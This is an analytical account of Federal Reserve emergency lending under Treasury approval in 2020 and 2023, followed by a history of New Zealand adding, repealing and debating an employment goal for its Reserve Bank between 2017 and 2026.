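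The compromise law, enacted on 27 December, barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for any programme that was "the same as" one that had received CARES Act money, except the programme for asset-backed securities. Toomey secured an end to new lending by the existing programmes, with a few extra days for Main Street loans already in progress, but the law did not forbid programmes that were merely similar. A new municipal programme with different borrowers and terms might therefore be lawful, and the fund still held about $95 billion that could support it.

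These two months are the best evidence that the Secretary's approval was more than a formality. The Federal Reserve wanted to continue, said so in public and had to stop. The evidence is limited, though, because markets had been calm for months and Mnuchin could refuse without much fear of an immediate crash. He was also about to leave office, and a successor from the other party would have to deal with the consequences. He had approved every programme in March and April, when refusing would have been dangerous.

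### A weekend in March 2023

The next test of the lending limits came when Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, after depositors learned how much its bonds had fallen in value as interest rates rose steeply. Many other banks held similar bonds. On Sunday the Federal Reserve announced the Bank Term Funding Program under section 13(3). Treasury Secretary Yellen, who had signed the 2015 letter to Vitter as head of the Federal Reserve, approved the program.

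The programme lent to banks for up to a year, much longer than they could normally borrow from the Federal Reserve. It accepted government bonds and similar securities as collateral and valued them at face value, whatever their current price. A bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that would sell for only $85. Banks could therefore repay depositors without selling bonds at a loss.

It also showed how flexible the limits were. Thousands of banks were eligible, so the programme easily met the requirement for broad-based eligibility. Congress had required a "lendable value" for all collateral but had never set a safety margin, and in this example the margin was minus $15. To cover the gap, the Federal Reserve relied on its claim to the borrowing bank's other assets and on up to $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The December 2020 law did not prevent this use of the fund,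 because the new programme was not the same as any that Mnuchin had closed.

The penalty rate was only 0.1 point above a one-year market rate. By the end of 2023 that market rate had fallen so far that banks could profit by borrowing from the programme and leaving the money on deposit at the Federal Reserve. Banks did so, and lending climbed past $160 billion in early 2024. The Federal Reserve raised the rate in January and stopped making new loans in March. The one-year limit in the 2015 rule worked as intended, ending the programme without a new decision.

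### Restraint or cover

On one reading, the need for the Secretary's approval restrained the Federal Reserve. The Treasury put at risk less than a quarter of the money Congress voted in 2020, the Main Street terms were strict, and the programmes closed when Mnuchin wanted. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that the power to approve in practice lets the Secretary dictate terms, because the Federal Reserve is unlikely to abandon a whole programme in a crisis over a condition it dislikes.

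On the other reading, needing the Treasury Secretary's approval made it easier for the Federal Reserve to do more. In 2008 it had faced Congress's anger largely alone. In 2020 it bought corporate bonds and a state's debt with the Secretary's approval and money from Congress, so each of the three could blame the others if something went wrong. Congress had also instructed the Treasury to seek programmes for businesses and local governments. No Secretary is known to have turned down a new programme that the Federal Reserve proposed.

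The second reading fits the start of a panic better, when the Secretary and the Federal Reserve want much the same thing and the signature mostly adds political support. The first fits better once markets have calmed, when their interests can diverge and the Secretary can change the terms or refuse a renewal. Congress chiefly wanted to prevent bad rescues from starting, and the veto has hardly been tested on that point. The Federal Reserve did not save any single large firm in these years because the law banned such rescues and because no large firm outside banking came as close to failure as AIG had.

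Because responsibility is shared, voters cannot easily find out whom to blame if the Main Street programme was too cautious. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation would divide lending decisions by risk. The Treasury alone would decide on loans that borrowers may well be unable to repay, which amount to public spending, while the Federal Reserve would again lend on its own authority when the risk is small. The Treasury would decide which group each loan belonged in. This would make responsibility clearer, but also return to the Federal Reserve part of the power that Congress took from it in 2010.

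The limits may also slow the response to a future panic, as Bernanke and Powell feared. Getting approval has caused little delay so far, since the Treasury agreed within days in March 2020 and over a weekend in 2023. New kinds of lending took longer to set up. The Main Street programme, announced in spring 2020, bought its first loans only in July, after long work on its terms. The greater danger is a crisis that begins with one firm outside banking and spreads too quickly for officials to close the firm safely. The Federal Reserve could lend only to the markets around the firm, and only once the damage had reached them. It would be in a similar position if a panic began while the Treasury Secretary disagreed about the need for help, as Mnuchin did in calmer conditions.

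## How New Zealand added an employment goal, 2017 to 2019

New Zealand's government rewrote its central bank's mandate in 2018 without a crisis to respond to. The economy had grown faster since 2008 than many comparable ones, and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had never needed to cut its policy rate, the Official Cash Rate, close to zero. The change followed the 2017 election, after which Labour formed a coalition government with New Zealand First, a smaller party that had long disliked the single inflation goal, and the two agreed to reform the Reserve Bank Act.

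### Why the government wanted an employment goal

The coalition agreement explains how quickly the change came better than why it happened. When the law passed, Labour finance minister Grant Robertson credited the agreement and noted that work had begun in the government's first 100 days (*Reserve Bank Act modernised to include focus on employment*, 2018). New Zealand First called reform of the Act a "cornerstone policy" in its election campaign and in the coalition talks, according to Scoop's *NZ First Welcomes Phase 2 of Reserve Bank Act Review*. But Labour did not need its partner to push it. RNZ's *Govt gives RBNZ biggest shakeup in 30 years* (2018) describes the employment goal as well signalled by Labour before the vote.

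Discontent with the single goal was much older. Some critics thought the Reserve Bank gave inflation too much weight and jobs too little. They also blamed it for an expensive currency, because high interest rates attract foreign money, which pushes up the New Zealand dollar and makes exports harder to sell. Lars Svensson, whose work on inflation targets appears earlier, reviewed monetary policy for the government in 2001, and a parliamentary committee reviewed it again in 2007. The single goal remained in place after both reviews. The idea of an employment goal came from this discontent, but its supporters could not change the law until an election put them in government.

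Low inflation is the weakest of the possible causes of the change. New Zealand Treasury's *Reserve Bank Act review*, a March 2018 impact statement, attributes several years of low inflation to cheaper oil, weak inflation abroad and a strong currency. But inflation had averaged close to 2 percent over ten years, and people still expected 2 percent in the long run. A central bank also doesn't need an employment goal to justify cutting rates when inflation is below target. Japan's government had responded to low inflation by demanding a higher target, whereas New Zealand's kept the existing range of 1 to 3 percent. Low inflation probably helped by making the change look safe.

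### What the experts advised

The government had decided to add an employment goal to the Act before it asked for advice. In the terms of reference of November 2017, it told reviewers to recommend only how to add one. The Treasury therefore considered only options that included an employment goal, and it acknowledged this as a limit on its analysis.

In February 2018 the Treasury met bank economists, academics, business groups and trade unions. Several complained that there was "no clear problem definition", according to the New Zealand Treasury's *Summary of Stakeholder Engagement on Phase 1* (2018), and wanted evidence that something was wrong with the existing goal. Many argued that employment should be a secondary goal if it was added at all, because monetary policy has little effect on employment in the long run. A minority wanted a real change in the Reserve Bank's behaviour, and cited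 the deep American recession of the early 1980s as proof that high interest rates destroy jobs.

The Treasury argued that the law had fallen behind practice. By 2018 the Reserve Bank was already bringing inflation back to target gradually, to avoid needless swings in output. Only the Policy Targets Agreement between the minister and the governor required this, so their successors could return to a stricter policy without public debate. The Treasury expected that putting employment in the Act would make the flexible approach more durable. This is reasonable, but a later Parliament can also change an Act. One objection raised in the February meetings was that a different government might reverse the reform, and Parliament did so in December 2023.

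The Treasury also saw a risk that people would think the new goal meant the Reserve Bank cared less about inflation. If they then expected higher inflation, the Reserve Bank would have to keep interest rates higher to hold inflation at 2 percent, which could eliminate some of the jobs the goal was meant to protect. The Treasury thought a firm commitment to medium-term price stability would limit this risk.

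Robertson also appointed a panel of three outside experts. Central Banking's *Experts' panel appointed for RBNZ mandate review* lists them as Suzanne Snively, the chair and a former Reserve Bank director; Malcolm Edey, a former assistant governor of Australia's central bank; and Girol Karacaoglu, who headed a school of government. The Independent Expert Advisory Panel's *Review of the Reserve Bank Act* (2018) supported a dual mandate. The panel explained that the employment and inflation goals usually call for the same change in interest rates. If foreigners buy fewer New Zealand goods, both employment and inflation fall, and lower rates help raise both. The goals conflict when a war pushes up the price of oil, because prices rise while jobs disappear. Lower rates would then save jobs but add to inflation.

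There is little sign that the Reserve Bank resisted. The panel found that the bank and the Treasury were "already prepared to move to a dual mandate". In April 2018 John McDermott, an assistant governor, said the employment goal would "reinforce the flexibility" of the existing approach, but warned that the bank had limited influence over trends in the job market (Underhill, *McDermott says RBNZ limited in its ability to influence underlying employment trends*). Timing also favoured the minister. The 1989 Act required the minister to agree targets with an incoming governor, and Adrian Orr was about to start. If Orr had strongly objected, he would have begun his term in a dispute with the minister who had just appointed him.

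### Why sources give different dates

The change took three steps, so sources date it to 2018 or 2019 depending on which one they have in mind.

Robertson and Orr signed a new Policy Targets Agreement on 26 March 2018. It took effect the next day, when Orr's term began, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *New PTA requires Reserve Bank to consider employment alongside price stability mandate* (2018). But the 1989 Act still gave monetary policy one goal, and the agreement had to be consistent with the Act. The agreement, published in the New Zealand Gazette as *Policy Targets Agreement* (2018), therefore committed the Reserve Bank to "maintain a stable general level of prices, and contribute to supporting maximum sustainable employment". It also added employment to the list of things the Reserve Bank should try not to destabilise, which already included output, interest rates and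 the exchange rate.

The government introduced its amendment bill on 23 July 2018, and Parliament passed it on 18 December. The New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* (2018) gives 20 December as the date of royal assent, but the New Zealand Parliament's page for the bill (2018) gives 19 December.

Most of the Act, including the employment goal, took effect on 1 April 2019, which is why the New Zealand Treasury's *Removing the “dual mandate” from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act* (2023) refers to a "2019 amendment". The Reserve Bank had to consider employment from March 2018, but employment did not become a separate statutory goal until a year later.

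### Two goals without a ranking

The new section 8 of the Act gives monetary policy two economic objectives: to achieve stable prices over the medium term and to support "maximum sustainable employment". The price goal applies over the medium term because interest rates take time to affect prices. The Reserve Bank must support employment rather than achieve a given level of it, because monetary policy is only one influence on jobs. The word "sustainable" rules out pushing employment so high that inflation rises sharply.

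A one-word change gave employment more weight than the panel had intended. The panel had proposed stable prices "while supporting" employment, and explained that the Reserve Bank should consider jobs "but not at the expense of losing inflation control over the medium term". The Treasury's preferred option also protected medium-term price stability. The Cabinet instead chose "and supporting", according to *Reserve Bank Act Review*, a later New Zealand Treasury statement on the details. Parliament enacted the two goals as separate items of equal standing.

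The difference matters only when the goals conflict. After a jump in oil prices, for example, the panel's wording would have let the Reserve Bank bring inflation down slowly to protect jobs, as long as it did bring it down. Parliament's wording does not rank the goals, although it favours prices slightly because the Reserve Bank has to achieve price stability but only support employment. A lawyer could use that difference to argue that price stability comes first.

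Section 10 allows the minister's remit to include "a framework for weighting the economic objectives", provided that it does not contradict either objective. In the model described earlier, this would mean choosing λ, the weight on output. Robertson did not use this power, so the choice of λ stayed with the people who set interest rates. The first remit, which the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2019) announced in February 2019, kept the inflation range of 1 to 3 percent with a focus on 2 percent, and added the duty to support maximum sustainable employment.

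The remit also had no numerical target for employment. The panel argued against one because nobody can observe the maximum sustainable level of employment directly, and economists' estimates of it differ. People in the February meetings had mostly agreed, adding that the Reserve Bank would lose credibility if it had two numerical targets and could not hit both. Critics thought the goal was empty without a number. Infometrics' *The new PTA is disappointingly vague* (2018) called the March agreement "underwhelming" and pointed out that it is hard to hit a target without knowing what it is. Hartwich (2018), in *The Reserve Bank in Wonderland*, compared the governor to Humpty Dumpty, who makes words mean whatever he chooses.

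Both critics had a point, but a wrong unemployment target would have been worse than no number. If the true sustainable unemployment rate were 4.5 percent and the remit set a target of 4 percent, the Reserve Bank would have to keep interest rates too low, and inflation would rise until the Bank gave up on one of its targets. The drawback of having no number is that the Reserve Bank judges for itself whether it has met the goal.

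### From one governor to a committee

In 2018 the 1989 Act still provided for the governor to decide monetary policy alone. In practice, a Governing Committee of the governor and senior staff had made the decisions since 2013, though the governor could veto them or abolish the committee.

The Act replaced this with a Monetary Policy Committee of five to seven members. The governor, the deputy governor and one or two other staff sit with two or three outsiders, and staff must hold the majority. The committee sets interest rates by consensus or majority vote, and the governor has a casting vote. It normally cannot meet without at least one outsider. In the February meetings, a minority had wanted outsiders to hold the majority, reasoning that staff who could not persuade even one of them probably had a weak case. Most preferred a staff majority, partly because they feared that a minister could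 politicise the committee through the outsiders.

A Treasury official may attend and speak at meetings but not vote. The official shares information about taxes and spending and helps coordinate them with monetary policy. The Treasury added this role, which the panel had not proposed. The official has less power than the Japanese government, which can submit proposals and request a delay. Howard reports in *NZ Reserve Bank may be less of a 'fiefdom'* that economists generally welcomed the observer and the committee, and that some thought the Reserve Bank might become less of a "fiefdom".

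The committee must publish a summary of each meeting. The Treasury wanted the first charter, an agreement between the minister and governor on procedure and transparency, to require the committee to publish the number of votes on each side when members disagreed. The panel wanted the committee to describe the disagreement without giving the count.

The Reserve Bank must also review its own monetary policy at least every five years and send the report to the minister and Parliament. It completed the first review in 2022, four years after the employment goal became part of its instructions. *Our response to the 2022 monetary policy review* (Chen and Richardson, 2025) lists the review's nine recommendations, including one to refine the measure of maximum sustainable employment.

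### Whether interest rates changed

Few experts expected the new goal to affect interest rates soon. In March 2018 Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, expected it to make no immediate difference to the Reserve Bank's behaviour and forecast the next rate rise for late 2019 (*A new era*, 2018). The experts quoted in Bell's *No need to fear RBNZ’s new PTA* (2018) held similar views. A *NZ Herald* editorial judged that the agreement differed from earlier ones "in sentiment but not substance".

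The forecast rate rise did not happen. The Reserve Bank held its rate at 1.75 percent through 2018, then cut it to 1.5 percent in May 2019, at the new committee's first decision, and to 1 percent in August. The cuts began five weeks after the Act took effect, but the timing alone does not show that the employment goal caused them.

The employment goal is unlikely to have caused the 2019 rate cuts. Westpac's economists thought in 2018 that employment was already at or above its sustainable level while inflation was below target. In August 2019 the central bank's committee judged that employment was around its maximum sustainable level and inflation was below 2 percent. Low inflation was a clear reason to cut rates, while the level of employment gave little reason to cut them and perhaps some reason to raise them. The old inflation goal therefore explains the cuts at least as well as the two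 goals together. Growth was also slowing abroad, and the American and Australian central banks cut their rates in mid-2019 too.

According to the Treasury's 2023 statement, the Reserve Bank later also concluded that the dual mandate had made no material difference to its decisions, because the two goals had not been in conflict between 2017 and 2022. This evidence is useful but not independent, because the Reserve Bank itself estimates the sustainable level of employment and so decides whether the goals conflict. The new goal and the new committee also began on the same day, so nobody can fully separate their effects.

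### Which kinds of authority moved

Elected officials already controlled the main goal before 2018, since Parliament had chosen price stability and the governor could not change it. The minister and the governor both had to sign the old agreement, but the minister now issues the remit alone, normally every five years, after considering advice from the Reserve Bank that must later be published. The New Zealand Treasury's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Bill* (2018) argues that an agreement with the governor alone no longer made sense because a committee now makes policy. Under the Act, the minister was to reach agreement with the governor on the first remit only, but the government could impose that remit if they had not agreed within two months.

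The government also kept its override power, and could now suspend one goal by order while leaving the other in force. Parliament gained the right to strike down such an order, as well as any remit that a minister issued before the previous one had expired. These checks make it harder for a minister to change the goals suddenly, but they do little to constrain a government with a reliable majority.

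The minister gained power over appointments to the committee but lost some power to dismiss. The minister now appoints every member, including the deputy governor, whom the Reserve Bank's board used to appoint. The board must recommend each person first, but this is only a partial safeguard because the minister also appoints the board. The minister can no longer remove the governor just because monetary policy has performed badly. Members can lose their posts for breaching their duties, but the panel advised against dismissing anyone for an honest decision that turned out wrong. Up to seven people now share the blame for high inflation, which under the 1989 Act fell on the governor alone.

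The committee kept full control of interest rates and gained some discretion over its goals. The old law required the governor to pursue stable prices, while the new one gave the committee two goals and let it decide which to favor when they conflicted. Tucker's warning about vague objectives applies here, because a minister who appoints all the members of a committee with unranked goals can influence policy by choosing people who care more about jobs or more about inflation. By the end of 2019, the goals had not conflicted seriously enough to test this.

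## How New Zealand repealed the employment goal and kept disputing it, 2020 to 2026

The pandemic led to New Zealand's highest inflation in decades, and a new government blamed the employment goal for part of it. Parliament repealed the goal on 13 December 2023. There is little evidence that the goal caused the inflation, and in 2026 Labour promised to restore the goal. The election of November 2026 gave no bloc a majority, and at the end of that month price stability was still the central bank's only goal in law.

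### From emergency stimulus to 7.3 percent inflation

In March 2020 the Monetary Policy Committee cut the Official Cash Rate from 1 percent to 0.25 percent. Negative rates were not practical because nobody had made sure commercial banks' systems could cope with them. Michael Reddell, a former Reserve Bank economist and a persistent critic of the bank, argues in *Once over fairly lightly*, a post on his blog Croaking Cassandra, that the committee would probably have avoided very large bond purchases if it had fixed this problem earlier. Instead the committee bought government bonds on a large scale, and the Reserve Bank also lent commercial banks $19 billion at low interest rates (all sums in this section are in New Zealand dollars).

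The bond purchases exposed the public to losses if interest rates rose. The Reserve Bank paid for the bonds by crediting the accounts that commercial banks hold with it, and it pays interest on those accounts at its policy rate. When it later raised that rate, it owed more interest on the accounts, while the bonds paid the same interest and fell in value. The finance minister had agreed to cover any losses, which came to about $10.3 billion according to the National Party's *Independent review of Covid-19 monetary policy* (2026).

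According to the Otago Daily Times' *Govt to launch review of Reserve Bank's Covid response*, Paul Conway, the Reserve Bank's chief economist, argued in October 2025 that the purchases had almost paid for themselves by boosting the economy and therefore tax revenue. His claim depends on how much extra activity the purchases created, which is hard to measure. This activity was also less valuable once the economy was overheating.

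House prices rose by 30 percent in one year. In 2021 Grant Robertson, the Labour finance minister, added a clause to the remit that required the committee to assess how its decisions affected the government's housing policy. The clause, which has since been removed, did not change either goal. It let the government respond to public anger about house prices without taking over interest rate decisions, but it also meant the committee had more to explain.

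Inflation passed 3 percent, the top of the target range, in the June quarter of 2021. The committee began raising its interest rate in October. Inflation still reached 7.3 percent in 2022 and returned to the range only by September 2024, according to Newstalk ZB.

By July 2022 critics were saying that the Reserve Bank had neglected its main job. The economist Bryce Wilkinson told RNZ (2022) that the bank was spending time on matters "essentially peripheral to the prime goal of price stability". Nicola Willis, then National's finance spokesperson, wanted an independent inquiry whose findings would inform the choice of governor. Her party was in opposition and could not order one, but it promised voters a different mandate.

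### Nineteen days from coalition agreement to repeal

National and ACT, a smaller right-wing party, campaigned in 2023 on removing the employment goal. After the election they formed a government with New Zealand First, which had helped Labour introduce the goal. The three parties signed their coalition agreements on 24 November, and Parliament passed the repeal nineteen days later, whereas the 2018 amendment that introduced the goal had taken almost five months.

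Officials had little time to advise. The Treasury's options paper is dated 28 November in a list from the New Zealand Treasury (2026), and papers that Willis (2026) released indicate that the government wanted a bill within its first 100 days. The repeal dealt only with the employment goal. The released papers indicate that the government left three other questions for later: the medium-term focus of the price goal, the Treasury observer on the committee, and whether a committee should make the decisions.

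The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023), completed two days after the options paper, compares three ways to put price stability first. Parliament could delete the employment goal from the Act. The minister could leave the Act unchanged and issue a new remit that ranked employment second. Or the government could use its override power to suspend the employment goal for up to twelve months. The Treasury scored each option against five criteria.

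| Criterion | Amend the Act | New remit only | Temporary suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on price stability | ++ | + | + |
| Lasting legal framework | − | ++ | + |
| Speed and ease | 0 | + | + |
| International practice | 0 | + | − |
| Market and public confidence | + | + | −− |

The Treasury preferred a new remit. It thought this would be enough to make the committee concentrate on inflation, and it worried that repeatedly changing the Act would make further changes easier. It also pointed out that other countries were moving towards employment goals. In March 2023, for instance, a review of Australia's central bank had recommended giving equal consideration to price stability and full employment.

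Earlier in 2023 both the Treasury and the Reserve Bank had advised that the remit should make employment subordinate to price stability. The expert panel had recommended something similar in 2018, before the Cabinet changed its wording. Robertson issued a new remit in June 2023 without adopting the ranking. If he had adopted it, National would have had a weaker case for repeal, because the committee's instructions would have clearly put inflation first even though the law still mentioned employment.

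The Treasury's strongest objection was to using the override power. Commercial banks and the Reserve Bank warned that markets might react badly. Many people regarded the power as an emergency measure, and investors abroad might not understand why the government had used it. If ministers suspended a goal once, people might expect them to do it again. The power stayed unused because the harm looked larger than the benefit, an example of the deterrent in Susanne Lohmann's theory. The Treasury still thought the power could be useful in stagflation, when inflation and unemployment are both high and the two goals require opposite decisions.

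Ministers chose to amend the Act anyway. They had promised voters they would remove the goal, and no remit could do that while the Act still required the committee to consider employment. The Treasury accepted that an amendment would send a clearer signal. It expected Parliament to act under urgency, which allows a government to pass a bill without public hearings. As in 2018, the government decided before asking for advice, but this time it left almost no room for consultation.

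The repeal changed less for the committee than one would expect from the political argument over it. The committee's instructions still required it to avoid unnecessary instability in output and employment while pursuing price stability, and it has continued to refer to this duty in its published decisions. This arrangement resembles the one in place just before 2018. The committee can still consider jobs when it decides how fast to act, but it no longer has to treat employment as a goal equal to price stability.

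### Did the employment goal cause the inflation?

Prime Minister Christopher Luxon's government, which took office in November 2023, blamed the two goals for excessive inflation. This is right only if the committee kept interest rates low to protect jobs when a committee concerned only with prices would have raised them.

The committee's forecasts are evidence against this. As Reddell points out, through 2020 and the first half of 2021 they typically showed low inflation and high unemployment in the years ahead. A committee with either goal would have kept rates low given those forecasts. The forecasts were badly wrong because the committee expected the pandemic to reduce spending far more than it did, and a single price goal would not have corrected that error.

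The inflation and employment goals conflict mainly after a supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, and New Zealand had both supply shocks and excessive spending in 2021 and 2022. Reddell notes that the country was probably among the most overheated of all advanced economies. If so, employment was above its sustainable level, and a committee that read the employment goal correctly would have raised rates to meet that goal as well.

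The Reserve Bank first assessed its own record in November 2022, in a review of monetary policy from 2017 to 2022. The review found that the Bank's decisions had been consistent with the data available at the time. Conway said that inflation "could have been lessened at the margin" if the committee had raised rates earlier in 2021, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. The review defended the large stimulus of 2020 as the choice officials were least likely to regret, since they thought it would be easier to bring down high inflation later than to escape deflation and depression. Good Returns' *RBNZ cleared of criticism over handling of pandemic* reported that the review also found no conflict between the inflation and employment goals during the period.

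Reddell objected that the Reserve Bank was assessing itself (RNZ, 2022). International experts had peer reviewed the work, which partly addresses his objection, but the objection is especially strong for employment because the Reserve Bank itself estimates its sustainable level.

A second review, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Post-COVID-19 inflation and monetary tightening* (September 2025), covered 2021 to 2024. The Bank accepted that an earlier or more aggressive response might have reduced inflation sooner. But it said this would have been difficult on the data available and "could have conflicted with the [Monetary Policy Committee's] mandate back then", since that mandate included employment. This is the best support for the government's claim from the Reserve Bank itself.

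Both reviews can be right because they assessed different policies. The first found that both goals had supported the committee's actual decisions. The second considered a much harsher policy that might have kept inflation down but pushed employment below its sustainable level. The goals could have conflicted in that case, but this does not show that the committee held back to protect employment. The pre-2018 agreement also required the governor to avoid needless swings in output, so a central bank with one goal would probably have rejected the harshest policy too.

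Central banks abroad offer another test, since many put inflation first and also reacted late. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target at 2 percent. British inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in October 2022, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026). Head Topics' *Bank of Canada Renewed Inflation Mandate Targets Two Percent Goal* reports that Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, has admitted that policymakers there were too slow to see how persistent inflation would be. Canada's framework centred on a 2 percent target, though under a December 2021 agreement the bank was also to seek maximum sustainable employment "when conditions warrant".

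New Zealand, which gave price stability and employment equal weight, started raising rates two months before Britain and five months before Canada. The European Central Bank, whose primary goal is price stability, waited until July 2022. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mandates. Gas prices did much more harm in Europe than in New Zealand, so Britain's higher inflation peak does not prove that its mandate was worse. But New Zealand's early start is evidence against the idea that an employment goal was a major cause of delay.

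The Treasury gave two further reasons to prefer a single goal. Employment is harder to measure than consumer prices, which makes mistakes more likely, and an employment goal might raise expected inflation, as the Treasury had warned in 2018. Both are plausible, but nobody has shown that either did much harm in New Zealand. The measurement problem remains under a single goal, because forecasting inflation still requires the committee to judge how far the economy is overheating. As for expectations, Conway said in 2025 that in the longer term they had stayed near the middle of the target range.

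The Treasury, the government's own adviser, wrote in November 2023 that removing the employment goal was unlikely to change the general stance of monetary policy, except in the rare cases when the goals diverged. If so, adding the goal is unlikely to have caused inflation of 7.3 percent.

### The independent review and its timing

Willis had called for an independent inquiry in 2022, but she did not tell the Reserve Bank she was considering one until July 2025, well over a year after she became finance minister. Cabinet approved the inquiry in August. She announced it in February 2026, with its findings to be published in September, a few weeks before the election.

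Chris Hipkins, the Labour leader, called this "another exercise in cynical political manipulation". He said that if Willis had really wanted to know how the Reserve Bank had performed, she would have started when she took office. Chlöe Swarbrick, co-leader of the Greens, also thought the timing suspicious. Willis replied that New Zealanders deserved to know about any mistakes.

Released documents support her account of the final delay. Dexter reports in *Reserve Bank review was originally due to be finished by March* that she had expected the review to finish by March 2026. Some reviewers the government approached were unavailable, and it took months to find two who could work at the same time. The documents also show that the government changed the terms of reference after the Reserve Bank suggested considering the benefits of its decisions as well as their costs. This evidence makes it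 unlikely that the government planned to publish just before the vote, but it does not explain why the government waited until the second half of its term to begin the review, as Hipkins had asked.

One reviewer was Athanasios Orphanides, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had been governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus and a member of the European Central Bank's Governing Council. The other was David Archer, a former assistant governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. Reddell, who has worked with Archer, dismissed the suggestion that either would write a report to embarrass Labour.

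Willis released the reviewers' report on 22 September 2026. They found that the committee's first response to the pandemic had been appropriate and effective, but that it had left the stimulus in place too long, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand review says COVID stimulus lasts too long* (2026). *'The stimulus was too strong for too long'*, from interest.co.nz, quotes their finding that it "took a full year for policy to adjust" after the initial stimulus had achieved its purpose. Their judgment was harsher than the Reserve Bank's own view that earlier action would have helped "at the margin".

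Ministers liked the review's opinion of the employment goal, but the review gave little evidence for it. Reddell writes that the reviewers "clearly did not like that amendment one little bit", and that Willis quoted their view in her press release. But he found no analysis in the report showing that the goal had changed any decision. The reviewers did not mention that Adrian Orr, who chaired the committee during the pandemic, had repeatedly said the goal made no difference. They also did not check whether central banks with two goals had done worse than those with one.

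Reddell's criticism carries some weight because he also thinks the reviewers were much too lenient on the committee's members. He suggests a page limit in the terms of reference may explain some of the gaps, though he notes the reviewers chose to bring up the employment goal themselves.

The terms of reference also covered only the committee's decisions, not how the finance minister, the Treasury or the Reserve Bank's board had supervised it, though they shared responsibility. Reddell observes that the committee recorded no dissenting vote during the pandemic and that the reviewers did not ask why. When the government replaced a single governor with a committee in 2019, one hope was that outsiders would challenge the staff. The lack of dissent in such an uncertain period suggests that they seldom did so or did not persist.

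The 2021 Act also gives the finance minister a different kind of political control. The minister can direct the Reserve Bank to keep a minimum level of capital and tell it how to manage financial risk. Capital absorbs losses, so these powers could limit large bond purchases. One of the review's twelve recommendations was that the government reconsider them. The reviewers also thought the Reserve Bank's board should not be able to refuse to carry out the committee's decisions.

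Willis asked the Treasury for more work on whether to give the committee more freedom to use its tools. Her government had repealed the employment goal to make the committee concentrate on inflation.

Reddell opposes that idea. In 2020 the Reserve Bank asked the finance minister to cover losses before it bought bonds, and he thinks unelected officials should always need such consent before they risk billions of public money. The argument resembles the American one about emergency lending, where the Treasury Secretary has to approve each programme. The reviewers worried that a minister might block necessary action in the next slump, but Reddell worries more about costs that nobody answerable to voters has approved. His concern seems stronger in this case, because the minister approved the 2020 purchases quickly and they still lost about $10 billion.

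### Frequent changes and Labour's pledge

In May 2026 the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, warned New Zealand against changing the mandate so often. Since 2019, according to The Business Times' *RBNZ's frequent remit adjustments risk policy error, OECD warns* (2026), governments had added and later removed both an employment goal and housing considerations, and had created a new committee. The OECD recommended leaving the mandate and remit unchanged for a full five-year cycle.

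The OECD argued partly that new instructions would add to the committee's workload while it was already dealing with a jump in fuel prices caused by the conflict between the United States and Iran. The Reserve Bank expected inflation of 4.2 percent in the second quarter. The OECD also feared that if people saw the pandemic review as political, the review could reopen the debate about the whole framework. The debate did reopen within three months, though probably more because of the election than the review, which was not yet out.

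Labour promised in August to bring back the employment goal. The Otago Daily Times' *Election race stokes investor fears on policy backflips* reports that Hipkins defended it as "not radical" and pointed out that Australia and the United States have similar mandates. He is right about those countries, but he does not address the OECD's objection, which was to how often the mandate changes. Monetary policy can work well under either kind of mandate, but changing the mandate after every election can still make it worse.

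BusinessDesk's *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial* reported that economists expected little difference from a restored employment goal. Westpac thought the goal could make inflation return to target slightly more slowly. The Official Cash Rate might rise more slowly or peak slightly lower, and the committee might tolerate a temporary overshoot of inflation when the job market was weak. These forecasts were similar to those of 2018, though Westpac had more reason this time to expect some effect. Unemployment was 5.7 percent in the September quarter of 2026 and inflation was 3.7 percent, above the target range. The employment goal would have called for lower interest rates and the inflation goal for higher ones, so the committee would have had to choose between the goals, which it had not needed to do in 2019.

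Reports conflicted on what New Zealand First wanted. In July, interest.co.nz's *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'* reported that Peters, the party's leader, favoured the return of an employment goal alongside the inflation target. In New Zealand politics, swallowing a dead rat means accepting a distasteful policy for the sake of a coalition, as New Zealand First had done with the repeal in 2023. Luxon said the idea "looks like a soft outreach to Labour". But the Otago Daily Times article lists a return to a single mandate among New Zealand First's proposals.

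The July report is much more likely to be correct. The Reserve Bank already had a single mandate in 2026, as the Otago Daily Times article explains, so it could not return to one. Luxon's reply also makes sense only if Peters had moved towards Labour's position. New Zealand First's statements from 2017, when it campaigned to reform the Reserve Bank Act, support this reading too.

### The election of 7 November 2026

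The preliminary count on election night gave the governing parties a narrow majority, 67 of 131 seats, and analysts at Brown Brothers Harriman, an American bank, saw less risk of a change to the mandate, according to EconoTimes' *New Zealand Vote May Lower RBNZ Mandate Risk, FXStreet Says* (2026). After officials counted almost 485,000 special votes, including those of New Zealanders living abroad, National lost two seats and the coalition lost its majority.

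| Party | Seats, official result |
|---|---|
| National | 40 |
| Labour | 36 |
| Greens | 17 |
| ACT | 13 |
| New Zealand First | 12 |
| Opportunity | 7 |
| Te Pāti Māori | 5 |

Te Ao Māori News' *LIVE* (2026) gives National, ACT and New Zealand First 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori have 58, and the article counts 65 for the left only by including Opportunity, a centrist party that had never been in Parliament. Hipkins acknowledged that Opportunity's support would not be enough to put him in office, which AP's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026) described as an apparent concession of defeat.

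Luxon therefore needed Opportunity as well as his two existing partners. Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, set five conditions for supporting a government. According to Outlook India's *One Seat Short Of Power*, they covered competition law, lobbying and political donations, health care, bottom trawling and climate policy. None concerned the central bank. Wong also refused to support a government in which Peters remained foreign minister, which made it harder to bring the four parties together.

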